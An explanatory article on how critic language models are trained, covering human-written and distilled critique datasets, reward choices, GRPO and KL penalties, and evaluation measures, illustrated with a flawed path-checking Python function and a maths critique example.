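# Training language models to write critiques: data, reward signals and pipelines

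## What a critic model does and how one is trained

A critic model is a language model that takes a question and an answer and describes what is wrong with the answer. Developers train critics mainly because human graders miss errors in the long, technical answers that language models now give, and because a written account of an error can help the model that made it produce a better answer.

The **generator** (also called the actor or policy) is the model that writes an answer to a question. The **critic** reads the question and the answer and writes a **critique**, a text that points out flaws and often suggests fixes. Many critiques end in a **verdict**, the critic's overall judgement of whether the answer is correct, given as a label or a score. If the generator then reads the critique and answers again, the new answer is called the **revision**.

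In an early OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) presented CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviews code and was trained on human ratings of its critiques. Much of the work since 2025 replaces the human rater with an automatic check, such as running the revised program against tests.

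### A function with a hole in it

A short programming task shows what a critic has to find. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers for a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. Only 12% of the participants who had an AI assistant wrote a secure version, against 29% of those without one. The assistant's code frequently checked whether the path began with "/safedir" and stopped there. McAleese and colleagues later gave the task to ChatGPT, which made the same kind of check. Condensed, its answer works like this:

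```python
import os

def get_file_object(path):
    safe = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith(safe):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full, "r")
```

`startswith()` compares characters, not directories, so the function opens /safedir_backup/keys.txt because that path begins with /safedir. A symbolic link inside /safedir can also get past the check, since it redirects to another file that can be anywhere on the disk. The documentation of Python's *os.path* module lists `realpath()` as the function that resolves such links. `abspath()` only tidies the text of the path, though this does block one well-known attack by collapsing /safedir/../etc/passwd to /etc/passwd, which then fails the check.

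CriticGPT's comment on this line identified both holes and recommended `os.path.commonpath()`, which compares whole directory names, "or a more robust method". `commonpath()` alone closes only the first hole, so a critique can identify flaws correctly and still suggest a fix that is incomplete.

### How a critic differs from a reward model

A reward model also reads a question and an answer, but it returns a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard way to train one. People compare two answers to the same question, and the model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. If the scores are $r_c$ for the chosen answer and $r_r$ for the rejected one, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

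$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

and training minimises $-\log P$. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because only the difference counts.

No one could tell from a low score alone whether the fault in the file function lies in the path check or in the error message. The main argument for critics in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is that a reward model reduces many criteria to one number, which gives the generator little to act on. The distinction between the two kinds of model is not sharp, however, because a critic's verdict can serve as a score, and a reward model can score critiques as easily as it scores answers. CriticGPT learned from a reward model that scored critiques.

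### Three uses, three kinds of critic

The first use of a critic is to help a person grade an answer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that human trainers compare ChatGPT's answers to help train it, and that its mistakes become harder to spot as it improves. In the summarisation study by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws with a critic's help. A critic used this way can raise some doubtful points, because a person can throw out a bad comment. It should still limit them, because according to OpenAI, trainers sometimes graded wrongly after reading about a flaw that did not exist.

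When a critique goes to a generator for revision, there may be no person to discard bad comments. A false alarm about a correct program can lead the generator to break it, so the critic must recognise answers that need no change. The critic must also give advice the generator can carry out, though it need not be the larger model. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics, one with 4 billion parameters, to advise six coding agents while they worked. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, the share of issues the agents resolved rose by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points.

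A critic can also score answers while another model trains. The critique itself may then go unread, but the score should rank answers correctly and be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. *ExecuCritic* (2026) has its critic write a short critique of a program and then a pass-or-fail verdict, and uses the probability of "pass" as the score. These scores matched real pass rates better when the critic wrote the critique first than when the model produced a number directly.

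These uses pull the training reward in different directions. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trained critics on three alternative rewards:

- a judge model's rating of the critique alone, averaged over six criteria such as specificity and faithfulness
- a comparison of the revision with the original answer, made without sight of the critique, worth 1 for better, 0.5 for equal and 0 for worse
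- one score for the critique and the revision together

Rating the critique alone suits a critic whose critiques people will read. Comparing the answer before and after revision suits a critic that guides revisions, but it also rewards a useless critique when the generator improves the answer without its help. The joint score addresses this weakness by measuring whether the generator used the feedback and whether the criticised part of the answer improved.

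### Judging and helping

All three uses depend on the ability to judge whether an answer is right and the ability to help by writing something that leads to a better one. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls these discriminability and helpfulness. "This function is insecure" is a correct judgement of the file function but almost no help in fixing it. A critic that always advises replacing `startswith()` would help here but do harm wherever the check was already sound.

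Saunders and colleagues trained models on separate tasks for answering yes or no to whether an answer has flaws and for writing the critique. They found no clear sign that critique-writing was catching up with judging as the models grew, and concluded that large models may recognize flaws that they do not put into words. Critics can also find flaws that classifiers miss. Where the best yes-or-no classifier of McAleese and colleagues was most confidently wrong, their critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time.

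Xi and colleagues measure the quality of a critic's advice separately from its judgement. An oracle, a checker with access to the correct answer, supplies the verdict, so critics can differ only in the advice they give. Every critic they tested did better with the oracle, which means that some of the earlier failures came from poor judgement. Their own critic, which was trained on judging first, still did best with the oracle. They infer that practice in judging also improves the advice.

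### Four measures and one count

Suppose a critic reviews 100 answers, 40 right and 60 wrong, and each wrong answer contains exactly one flaw. The critic reports 75 flaws, of which 45 are real. Its **recall**, the share of real flaws it reports, is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Its **precision**, the share of reported flaws that are real, is 45 out of 75, or 60%. The other 30 reported flaws are invented, and papers often call these hallucinated bugs.

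Now the generator revises all 100 answers. Suppose 24 of the wrong ones become right and 6 of the right ones become wrong. The **correction rate** is 24% of all answers, or 40% of the wrong ones. The **damage rate** is 6% of all answers, or 15% of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 40% to 58% (40 + 24 − 6).

That sum works only when both rates are shares of all answers, and papers are not always clear about which share they report. Xie and colleagues define their rates as shares of the initially wrong and initially right programs, but their figures add up only as shares of all programs. Before revision, 7.88% of programs passed. Revision fixed 4.73% and broke 0.85%, which gives the 11.76% that passed afterwards. That 0.85% is about 11% of the programs that had been right.

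A critic that helps one generator can hurt another. Xie and colleagues simulated a weak critic that fixes 15% of wrong answers and makes 30% of right ones wrong. After one revision, a generator that starts at 10% accuracy rises to 20.5%, while one that starts at 50% falls to 42.5%. Revision lowers accuracy whenever the generator starts above one third, so results on hard problems, where nearly every first answer is wrong, are weak evidence of how the critic will do on easy ones.

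### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains a critic to imitate example critiques. The model is given a question $x$, an answer $y$ and an example critique $c$, and training raises the probability it assigns to each successive word of that critique. The loss is the average of $-\log \pi(c \mid x,y)$, where $\pi$ is the critic. Saunders and colleagues excluded the words of the passage and the answer from this loss so that their model learned to write the critique and not to reproduce the text under review.

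Reinforcement learning has the critic write its own critiques, gives each a reward $r$, and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this by moving the model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi}\big[\, r(c)\, \nabla \log \pi(c \mid x,y) \,\big]$$

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares this formula with the one for supervised fine-tuning. Both methods raise the log-probability of some text. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from a fixed collection and weights it all equally, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own text and weights it by reward.

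Many critic papers use a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several critiques of the same answer and computes a weight for each by subtracting the group's mean reward from the critique's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one critique in four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful one gets a weight of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, every weight is zero, so the critic learns nothing from that answer.

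Left to itself, this procedure can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) works against that. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the critic as it stood before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. With $\beta = 0.01$, a critique that has become 150 times as likely as it was at the start costs about 0.05 of reward. The purpose, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, is to keep the model close to the training distribution. A learned reward is least reliable on text unlike anything in its own training data.

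### The usual order of work

1. *Example critiques.* People or other models write critiques of answers. Some of these answers contain planted flaws, errors that someone put in on purpose so that their place and nature are known.
2. *Warm start.* The critic learns from the examples by supervised fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues give a reason for not skipping this step: only a small fraction of possible critiques leads to a successful revision, so an unprepared critic would rarely earn a reward to learn from. The warm start also teaches the format. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) that includes a closing verdict, which an automatic reward can then check.
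3. *Reward.* The developers decide what to pay for: high human ratings, correct verdicts, successful revisions, or flaws that a check confirms. *SWE-Critix* (2026), a critic of coding agents' work, gets +1 if its yes or no agrees with the test results and −1 if it does not.
4. *Reinforcement learning.* The critic practises on new answers under the chosen reward, usually with a KL penalty.
5. *Tuning.* The developers settle how readily the finished critic should report a problem. CriticGPT, for one, uses a search procedure with an adjustable preference for longer critiques.
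6. *Testing.* They measure the critic on answers that it has not seen, ideally with natural errors as well as planted ones.

One reason for this order is that written critiques are harder to obtain than test results. *SWE-Critix* therefore used a small part of its data for the warm start and the remaining 91.3%, which had test results but no written reasoning, for reinforcement learning. Some projects replace step 4 with a simpler method. *Steer, Don't Solve*, for example, trained directly on pairs of better and worse critiques.

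How much each training stage helps depends on the ability being measured. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter critic to judge proposals for machine-learning experiments before anyone runs them. Most of its gain came from the warm start, when imitating about 11,000 model-written critiques raised its accuracy from 49.9% to 62.4%. Reinforcement learning on another 15,500 examples raised it to 66.7%. The verdicts of Xie and colleagues' critic also improved mostly during the warm start, which raised macro F1, a combined score of recall and precision, from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning raised it only to 69.1. However, that critic led to better revisions only after reinforcement learning, when the pass rate after revision rose to 11.76%, from 8.36% both before and after the warm start.

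### Which critique deserves the higher reward?

Here are three invented critiques of the file function. Each ends with the verdict "incorrect".

> **Critique A.** The `startswith()` check accepts /safedir_backup/keys.txt, which is outside /safedir. The code should compare directories with `commonpath()` instead. An attacker can also escape /safedir with a path such as /safedir/../etc/passwd.

> **Critique B.** The function opens files in read mode only, so callers cannot write. It has no docstring.

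> **Critique C.** (1) Files open in read mode only. (2) There is no docstring. (3) The directory name is hard-coded. (4) A relative path such as notes.txt skips the check. (5) Paths containing ".." defeat the check. (6) `startswith()` accepts /safedir_backup. (7) A symbolic link inside /safedir can lead outside it. (8) The error message omits the path.

Critique A finds the `startswith()` bug but also makes a claim that is false because `abspath()` removes the ".." before the check. Critique B contains only nitpicks, complaints that are true but unimportant. CriticGPT objected to the read mode in the original function, and McAleese and colleagues concede that it overstated some issues in that sample. Critique C identifies both serious flaws but also includes four nitpicks and two false claims (points 4 and 5).

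| | Serious flaws found | Nitpicks | False claims | Recall | Precision, nitpicks counted as real flaws | Precision, nitpicks not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0 of 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 2 of 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 75% | 25% |

(Recall here covers the two serious flaws only.)

McAleese and colleagues pose almost the same puzzle with two critiques, A and B. One is partly wrong but more useful than the other, which contains no errors but misses the serious problem. Raters answered separate questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7, about whether a critique caught the known bug, missed anything severe, included a nitpick or invented a flaw. They also gave each critique an overall rating, which the reward model learned to predict.

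Different automatic rewards rank the three critiques differently. A reward for correct verdicts gives all three the same score, although nothing in B suggests that the critic noticed the bug. If the reward is based on the revision, the ranking depends on which tests are run. A test with /safedir_backup favours A and C over B, while a test with a symbolic link favours C, the only critique that points to the repair this test requires. A check on whether each reported problem exists would lower the scores of A and C for the claim about ".." and find nothing false in B.

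## Collecting critiques written by people

A critic learns from example critiques which problems to mention, how much detail to give and when to report nothing. If the examples resemble critique B, the critic will produce nitpicks too, so the annotators' instructions shape its behaviour before any reward does. Saunders and colleagues describe one such collection in detail and published the data, which includes tens of thousands of human-written critiques, revisions and judgements of critiques.

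### Six tasks around one answer

Saunders and colleagues chose topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Labelers read a passage and wrote one to eight topics for it, each with a summary. Answering had to take more than a keyword search. Labelers usually included one topic that the passage did not cover, for which the right answer is empty. This gave over 6,000 questions on over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages.

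They then defined six tasks. The example below comes from a story about a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The question is what the story's setting is.

| Task | The model reads | The model writes | Example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | question | answer | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom | 6,235 |
| Judging whether flaws exist | question, answer | yes or no | Yes | 31,279 |
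| Critiquing | question, answer | critique | The answer should mention the video game | 15,277 |
| Judging helpfulness | question, answer, critique | yes or no | Yes | 41,724 |
| Revising with a critique | question, answer, critique | revision | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft | half of 14,323 |
| Revising without a critique | question, answer | revision | (same aim, no critique to follow) | half of 14,323 |

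The training set also kept 19,194 critiques from an earlier phase of the project, when labelers worked on ordinary summaries and question answering.

### Three rounds of collection

Most of these tasks start from a model's output, so the researchers collected the data in rounds. In the first round, they trained a model on questions and answers written by labelers. In the second, labelers critiqued and revised that model's answers. By the third, a model could write critiques, and labelers judged 8 to 16 of them for each answer, so helpfulness judgements outnumber written critiques by almost three to one.

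OpenAI hired contractors as labelers and paid them by the hour. In the critique round, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 and listed its flaws, roughly from most to least important. Each critique had to describe a single flaw specifically, so remarks like "This answer could be better" were not allowed. Labelers also marked each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level about twice as severe as the one before. When the project collected revisions, labelers fixed the flaws one at a time, producing a series of steadily better answers.

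Answers without a critique counted as flawless, and labelers had to write at least one critique for any answer they rated below 7. This saved them from separately marking answers as flawed or flawless, but it also meant that an answer went into the data as flawless if the labeler overlooked its flaws.

### One model for all the tasks

The researchers trained a single model on all the tasks together so that it could use what it learned from answering questions when critiquing. A critique example contains the passage, the question and the answer, followed by a question about whether any critiques apply, and then the labeler's "Yes" and the critique. The answer usually comes from a model and contains a flaw, so leaving it out of the loss also keeps the model from learning to write bad answers.

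In this format every critique follows a "Yes", so the model will produce a complaint even about a perfect answer. To decide whether to ask for a critique at all, a user can first compute

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

from the probabilities the model gives to the two words. The same formula applied to the helpfulness question gives a score for each finished critique, which can serve to rank critiques or discard weak ones.

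### Testing the critic on its own teachers

Saunders and colleagues then tested whether the critic could help labelers from the same pool that had written its training data. Each labeler received a question and a summary and listed as many flaws as possible. Half of them also saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score, which they could copy and edit. The summaries came from the model, a person writing honestly, or a person who had hidden a flaw on purpose.

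Labelers with assistance reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without assistance, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labelers also reported more major and critical ones.

A longer list of flaws could simply mean that labelers had accepted false criticisms. The deliberately misleading summaries provide a check on this, because their writers knew where the flaw was. Labelers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. (Saunders and colleagues describe this as 50% more often, but the increase is closer to two thirds.) The writers also judged whether the other critiques of their summaries were valid:

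| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid flaws per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Assistance therefore raised recall with almost no loss of precision, although labelers reported more invalid flaws as well as more valid ones. The critic helped about as much as a second unaided labeler would have, since two labelers who each had an independent 27% chance of finding the hidden flaw would together find it 47% of the time (1 − 0.73²).

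People could check these summaries in about ten minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about answers that are hard to judge. The model's critiques were helpful less often than human ones, though more often than those of InstructGPT, a general instruction-following model not trained on the task.

The evidence that critiques improve revisions is weaker. Large models revised better with a critique than without one, but only when they first picked the best of several critiques by helpfulness score. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked better still. Small models gained little or nothing from revising.

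### Critiques written by a program

On some tasks a short program can write a perfect critique. Saunders and colleagues used four such tasks, which they chose because checking a critique is easier than solving the problem.

The simplest task is adding two six-digit numbers. If the model answers 505,579 + 900,050 with 1,505,629, the program compares this with the true sum, 1,405,629, and reports that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. In 3-SAT, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding such a choice can be hard, but a critique only has to name one clause that fails. For example, "not g, or f, or a" fails when g is true and f and a are false. The other two tasks are sorting words alphabetically and answering multiple-choice reading questions.

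The researchers first trained each model on 100,000 problems with correct solutions. They then added 100,000 judgements of the model's own answers, half of which were wrong, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers. Since the program could also check every critique the model wrote, the researchers could compare exactly what a model can detect with what it writes in its critiques.

Critiques written by programs contain no oversights or nitpicks and cost almost nothing. But they follow a fixed pattern and usually include the correction, so a critic can't learn from them how to decide which of several problems matters most or how to explain it.

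### Later datasets

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) later used human critiques to train a generator rather than a critic. Annotators commented on summaries of Reddit posts, a model wrote five revisions in response to each comment, and the researchers trained the generator on the best revision.

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a critic with 7 billion parameters, mainly for reasoning and general questions. They combined commissioned critiques with a larger set from Stack Exchange and Reddit, about 8,000 examples in all. On the forums, they treated comments on a post as answers and replies to those comments as critiques. When a reply claimed that an answer was wrong, they kept the reply only if it had more net votes than the answer.

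*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected feedback on answers to general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests. Other annotators then edited 14,461 of these answers using the feedback, which provided training data for a critic and a separate editing model.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), a more recent release, contains critiques of positions in areas such as ethics, decision theory and politics, along with ratings assigned by hand.

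| | Size | Who did the work | What they had to produce | Stated cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | 34,471 training critiques, including the earlier phase | OpenAI contractors | one specific flaw per critique | hourly pay, no total |
| Scheurer and colleagues | 5,000 training summaries, one comment each | experienced annotators from Surge AI | the single most important shortcoming, in any form | $40,000, including other labels and evaluation |
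| Shepherd (Wang and colleagues) | 1,317 commissioned examples | reviewers at the vendor RWS Moravia | comments sorted by type of error | $8 per example |
| HelpSteer3 (Wang and colleagues) | 81,642 answers, three critiques each | over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries | a fixed opening verdict, then an explanation, 2–10 sentences in all | none |
| Cooper and colleagues | 951 rated critiques, 478 of them model-written | six expert raters | scores for qualities such as correctness and clarity | 5–15 minutes per rating of a short text |

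### Experts or a crowd

The qualifications expected of an "expert" vary widely. Shepherd's reviewers were native English speakers with strong writing skills and at least a high-school degree. HelpSteer3 required qualifications such as a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code.

Reviewers need subject knowledge when judging a critique requires facts that aren't in the text. Wang and colleagues give the example of a critique claiming that the compound responsible for the smell of elderly people was nonanal, not nonenal. One study supports each compound, so writing skill alone would not help a reviewer decide.

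A reference answer can replace some of this expertise. Shepherd's annotators saw the correct answer beside the one under review, which made errors easier to spot. The trained critic doesn't see the correct answer when it is used, so it may learn to state corrections as confidently as annotators who did. The Shepherd study did not test this. Its human raters found that Shepherd gave more wrong verdicts than ChatGPT but also earned the top score more often.

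Using many annotators makes the feedback more varied in both style and content. In an earlier version of their work, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer's team wrote the feedback themselves and used only 100 examples. They could select good revisions by measuring how similar each was to the feedback. With feedback from many annotators, this method did no better than choosing at random, and they think the greater variety was the reason.

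### Free text or a form

An open request for feedback leaves annotators to decide what matters. Scheurer's team asked for only the most important flaw in an answer, which discourages nitpicks but leaves the other flaws unrecorded. Saunders's team asked for a full list with severity levels, which takes longer but records the other flaws too and still shows which are most serious.

Shepherd collected critiques through a form with categories such as arithmetic, logic and common sense. Its guidelines paired good critiques with bad ones. When the model had halved 48 and got 22, "48/2=24" was a bad critique because it gave the correction without an explanation. "Missing steps" was bad because it did not locate the error. The researchers later deleted all comments on redundancy and on consistency with the context because they were not helpful. They joined the remaining comments with words like "Firstly"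 and "Besides", so some of the phrasing that Shepherd learned to imitate was not written by the annotators.

HelpSteer3 combined the two approaches. Every critique began by rating the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, and the rest was free text. The researchers could compare these ratings across annotators and use them to filter the data.

### How far annotators agree

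Saunders and colleagues found that labelers comparing critiques agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers, so judging critiques was apparently no easier than judging answers. Scheurer's annotators agreed with each other on 70% of a selected sample of summary comparisons, and with the researchers on 81%.

Some published agreement figures are much higher because they describe filtered data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators which of two answers they preferred, using the same questions and answers as HelpSteer3. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They calculated this after keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropping pairs on which those three still differed widely. For HelpSteer2, the previous dataset in the series, *Diverging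 Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of only 0.389.

*PaperCritic* (2026) comes closer to measuring agreement about critiques. Three experts rated 226 points from reviews of seven machine-learning papers for soundness, severity and relevance to the paper's claims, with an agreement score of 0.597. None of these figures measures how often two annotators working alone would name the same flaw.

Wang and colleagues inspected early HelpSteer3 data and found that an annotator who disagreed with the rest tended to be mistaken, for example when one called an answer slightly helpful and four called it perfect. They therefore applied the same three-judgement rule to the critiques. This filtering removes careless work, but it poses a particular problem for critics because it will sometimes remove the only person who noticed a subtle error.

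### Natural and planted flaws

Critiques of ordinary model answers show the critic the mistakes it will later have to find, in realistic proportions, but nobody knows how many flaws the annotators missed. Planted flaws let researchers measure recall, as Saunders's team did with the misleading summaries. The team asked for severe flaws that take a reader a long time to find, such as a claim that contradicts an obscure part of the passage, or the omission of an important but easily overlooked detail.

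The flaws people plant deliberately may differ from the mistakes models actually make, so a critic trained only on planted flaws may learn to look for the wrong things. McAleese and colleagues nevertheless relied heavily on contractors who planted bugs in code. For most of its reasoning datasets, Shepherd instead prompted models to work through problems, aiming to get plausible natural errors.

### Answers without flaws

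A critic trained only on flawed answers has no example of how to critique a good one. Saunders's team handled this with the separate yes-or-no task. Under Shepherd's guidelines, annotators had to write that an answer contained no error when they found none, and leaving the space empty counted as a bad critique. The published breakdown of Shepherd's data lists only types of error, so the share of flawless answers is unclear.

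HelpSteer3 kept critiques that called an answer "perfectly helpful" when training the critic, but removed them when training the editing model because they don't identify anything to edit. The filter was also needed at inference, where the researchers generated ten critiques of each answer, discarded any that called it perfect, and passed up to three of the rest to the editing model.

### What imitation cannot teach

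The main limit of critiques written by people is that they leave out flaws the writer did not notice. Labelers reviewing model-written summaries reported no flaw in 46% of cases when unaided and in 22% when they had help. Some of the difference may come from nitpicks or mistaken criticism, but it suggests that many answers counted as flawless in the training data had flaws.

A critic trained on these labelers' work could show them flaws they had missed, probably because different people miss different things on different days. The critic learned from all of them and made eight attempts at critiquing each summary. Imitation can make up for lapses of attention, but not for errors that nobody in the pool would recognise. Saunders and colleagues accept that their model is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written.

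Imitation also copies unhelpful habits. Many of the HelpSteer3 critic's comments described an answer without suggesting improvements. The supervised loss could not discourage such comments because it weights all example text equally. To get about four useful critiques, the researchers generated 16 and ranked them by how many words such as "however" and "lack" they contained.

The imitated critiques still helped somewhat on difficult questions. On Arena Hard, a set of demanding user requests, an editing model trained to use the critiques scored 86.4, and one trained without them scored 84.5. Each score had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On the easier AlpacaEval questions, the model trained to use critiques scored lower, at 64.4 against 67.4.

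### From writing critiques to checking them

Recent projects use human critiques more sparingly. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call them expensive and hard to collect at high quality. They use the human critiques in HelpSteer3 as a reference and reward a critic for making the same main points in its own words. A second model learns to predict this reward for examples that have no human critique. *EnGRICH* (2026), which also draws on HelpSteer3, trains on 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 that record only which answer people preferred.

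Other projects let a model do some or all of the writing. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators assessed each pair of creative texts, and a model merged their comments into a checklist, removing vague remarks and resolving conflicts. In *MuseCritic* (2026), a model wrote all the song critiques, and eight music experts checked them. Two experts listened to each song, and both had to accept the critique. The model rewrote rejected critiques, and the training set included 2,199 critiques. The experts mainly checked for factual errors and unsupported claims. This protects precision, but a critique that contained no false claims could still pass if it missed the song's main weakness.

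## Producing training critiques with other models

Many critics learn from critiques that another language model wrote. In the usual method, **distillation**, a strong teacher model critiques a set of answers, and a smaller student model learns to imitate the critiques that pass a filter. This is cheaper than hiring annotators, but teachers make mistakes too, so data quality depends heavily on the filter.

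### Distillation step by step

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, trained a critic with 7 billion parameters to check solutions to maths problems. They began with distillation:

1. *Choose answers.* They took solutions from PRM800K, a collection in which people had labelled the individual steps as right or wrong.
2. *Prompt the teacher.* The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, critiqued one step at a time, because models tend to write only brief remarks when they review a whole solution at once. In a second round, it checked each step by another method or looked for mistakes in its first critique.
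3. *Filter the critiques.* They kept a solution only if the second-round verdicts matched the human labels on every step up to the first error.
4. *Merge the rounds.* The teacher combined its two critiques of each step into one, following two handwritten examples.
5. *Fine-tune the student.* Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the resulting 4,500 or so critiques.

They measured the result with an F1 score,

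$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the share of wrong solutions in which the critic locates the first error and $b$ is the share of right solutions that it accepts. A critic that approves everything has $a = 0$ and scores zero. Fine-tuning raised the student's average F1 from 34.1 to 54.1, almost level with the teacher's 54.6. The teacher got that score without the second round, while the student learned from the more careful two-round critiques. This may explain how a model a tenth of the size caught up.

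The second round mattered most for wrong steps. In the final data, it had corrected a mistaken first verdict on 14% of the wrong steps and 3% of the right ones. Each critique stops at the first error, so the 4,100 wrong steps in the data imply that about nine in ten solutions were flawed. The student's training data therefore contained many correct steps but few flawless solutions.

### From GPT-4 critiques to newer judges

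In 2023, most distilled critics were trained to imitate GPT-4. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used a pool of 17 models to collect four answers to each of about 64,000 requests. GPT-4 then wrote one critique of each answer, following a prompt to act as a tutor and suggest improvements instead of supplying an answer. All 255,864 critiques were used to train UltraCM, a critic with 13 billion parameters.

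Auto-J and Prometheus, two other open judges from the same period, were also trained on GPT-4's critiques. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), Auto-J could assess a single answer or compare two. In *CriticEval* (2024), a test of critique ability, GPT-4's scores for answers had a correlation of 0.76 with human scores, well above 0.40 for Auto-J and 0.32 for UltraCM.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, argued that student models pick up the flaws in their teacher's critiques, and tried to reduce them by using four teacher models. GPT-4, an early Claude model and two open models each listed the problems in an answer, giving every problem a location, a suggested fix and a severity. GPT-4 then judged every item and wrote a final critique from the ones it accepted. The models did not discuss the answers with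 each other, because in earlier trials one model's critique had easily swayed the others.

This produced 32,100 training critiques. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored an F1 of 75.2 at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same model scored 58.7 when trained on UltraFeedback's critiques, although that set is about eight times as large. It scored 67.8 with Auto-J's data and 49.8 with Prometheus's.

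Having four teachers seems to explain little of the advantage. GPT-4 rated critiques from a student taught by all four at 5.17 out of 10, and those from a student taught by GPT-4 alone at 5.07. Background information that GPT-4 prepared for each question made more difference. It consisted of a task description, a list of criteria and, except in maths and coding, a reference answer. The student learned to write this information before its critique, and leaving it out of training lowered the rating from 5.71 to 5.12.

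Some newer judges depend less on a teacher's critiques. DeepSeek-GRM, also covered in *Sailing by the Stars*, writes its own principles for scoring each answer. *EnGRICH* used Qwen3.7-Max to turn points from human critiques into scoring criteria. These criteria help a second model check the critic's reasoning during training. In *ConsistRM* (2026), the critic learns from its own critiques. Plain distillation is still used as a warm start, for example with the 11,000 model-written critiques in *Verify Less, Evolve More*.

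### What the filters let through

The simplest filter keeps a critique if its verdict matches the known correctness of the answer. This removes critiques that approve wrong answers but keeps lucky guesses. Suppose a teacher understands 60 of 100 answers and guesses on the other 40. About 20 of the guesses will be right, so the filter keeps 80 critiques, and a quarter of them give poor reasons for a correct verdict. Yang and colleagues made guesses less likely to pass by requiring the critique to identify the first wrong step.

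Even then, the reasoning can be wrong, as in an example that Yang and colleagues chose to show off their finished critic. The problem concerns four consecutive positive even numbers, $x$, $x+2$, $x+4$ and $x+6$, whose sum is a perfect square, so that $4x+12=y^2$. The solution claims that $y-2$ and $y+2$ must both be divisible by 4. Yang and colleagues mark this step as wrong, and the critic agrees, explaining that $y$ only has to be even. But the claim is true, because $x$ is even, so $(y/2)^2=x+3$ is odd, which makes $y/2$ odd and both $y-2$ and $y+2$ divisible by 4.

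The critique omits the fact that $x$ is also even. With $x=2m$ and $y=2k$, the equation becomes $2m+3=k^2$, so $k$ is odd, and both $y-2=2(k-1)$ and $y+2=2(k+1)$ are multiples of 4. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, they are 4 and 8. The solution's claim is true, although the step doesn't adequately justify it. A verdict filter would keep this critique even though its main objection is false.

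A stricter filter keeps a critique only if a generator that reads it produces a correct revision. Xi and colleagues built their warm start this way, using critiques from a model the same size as their critic. The filter removes most advice that misleads the generator. But like a reward based on revisions, it can credit a useless critique when the generator corrects the answer on its own, and it discards an accurate critique if the problem is too hard for the generator.

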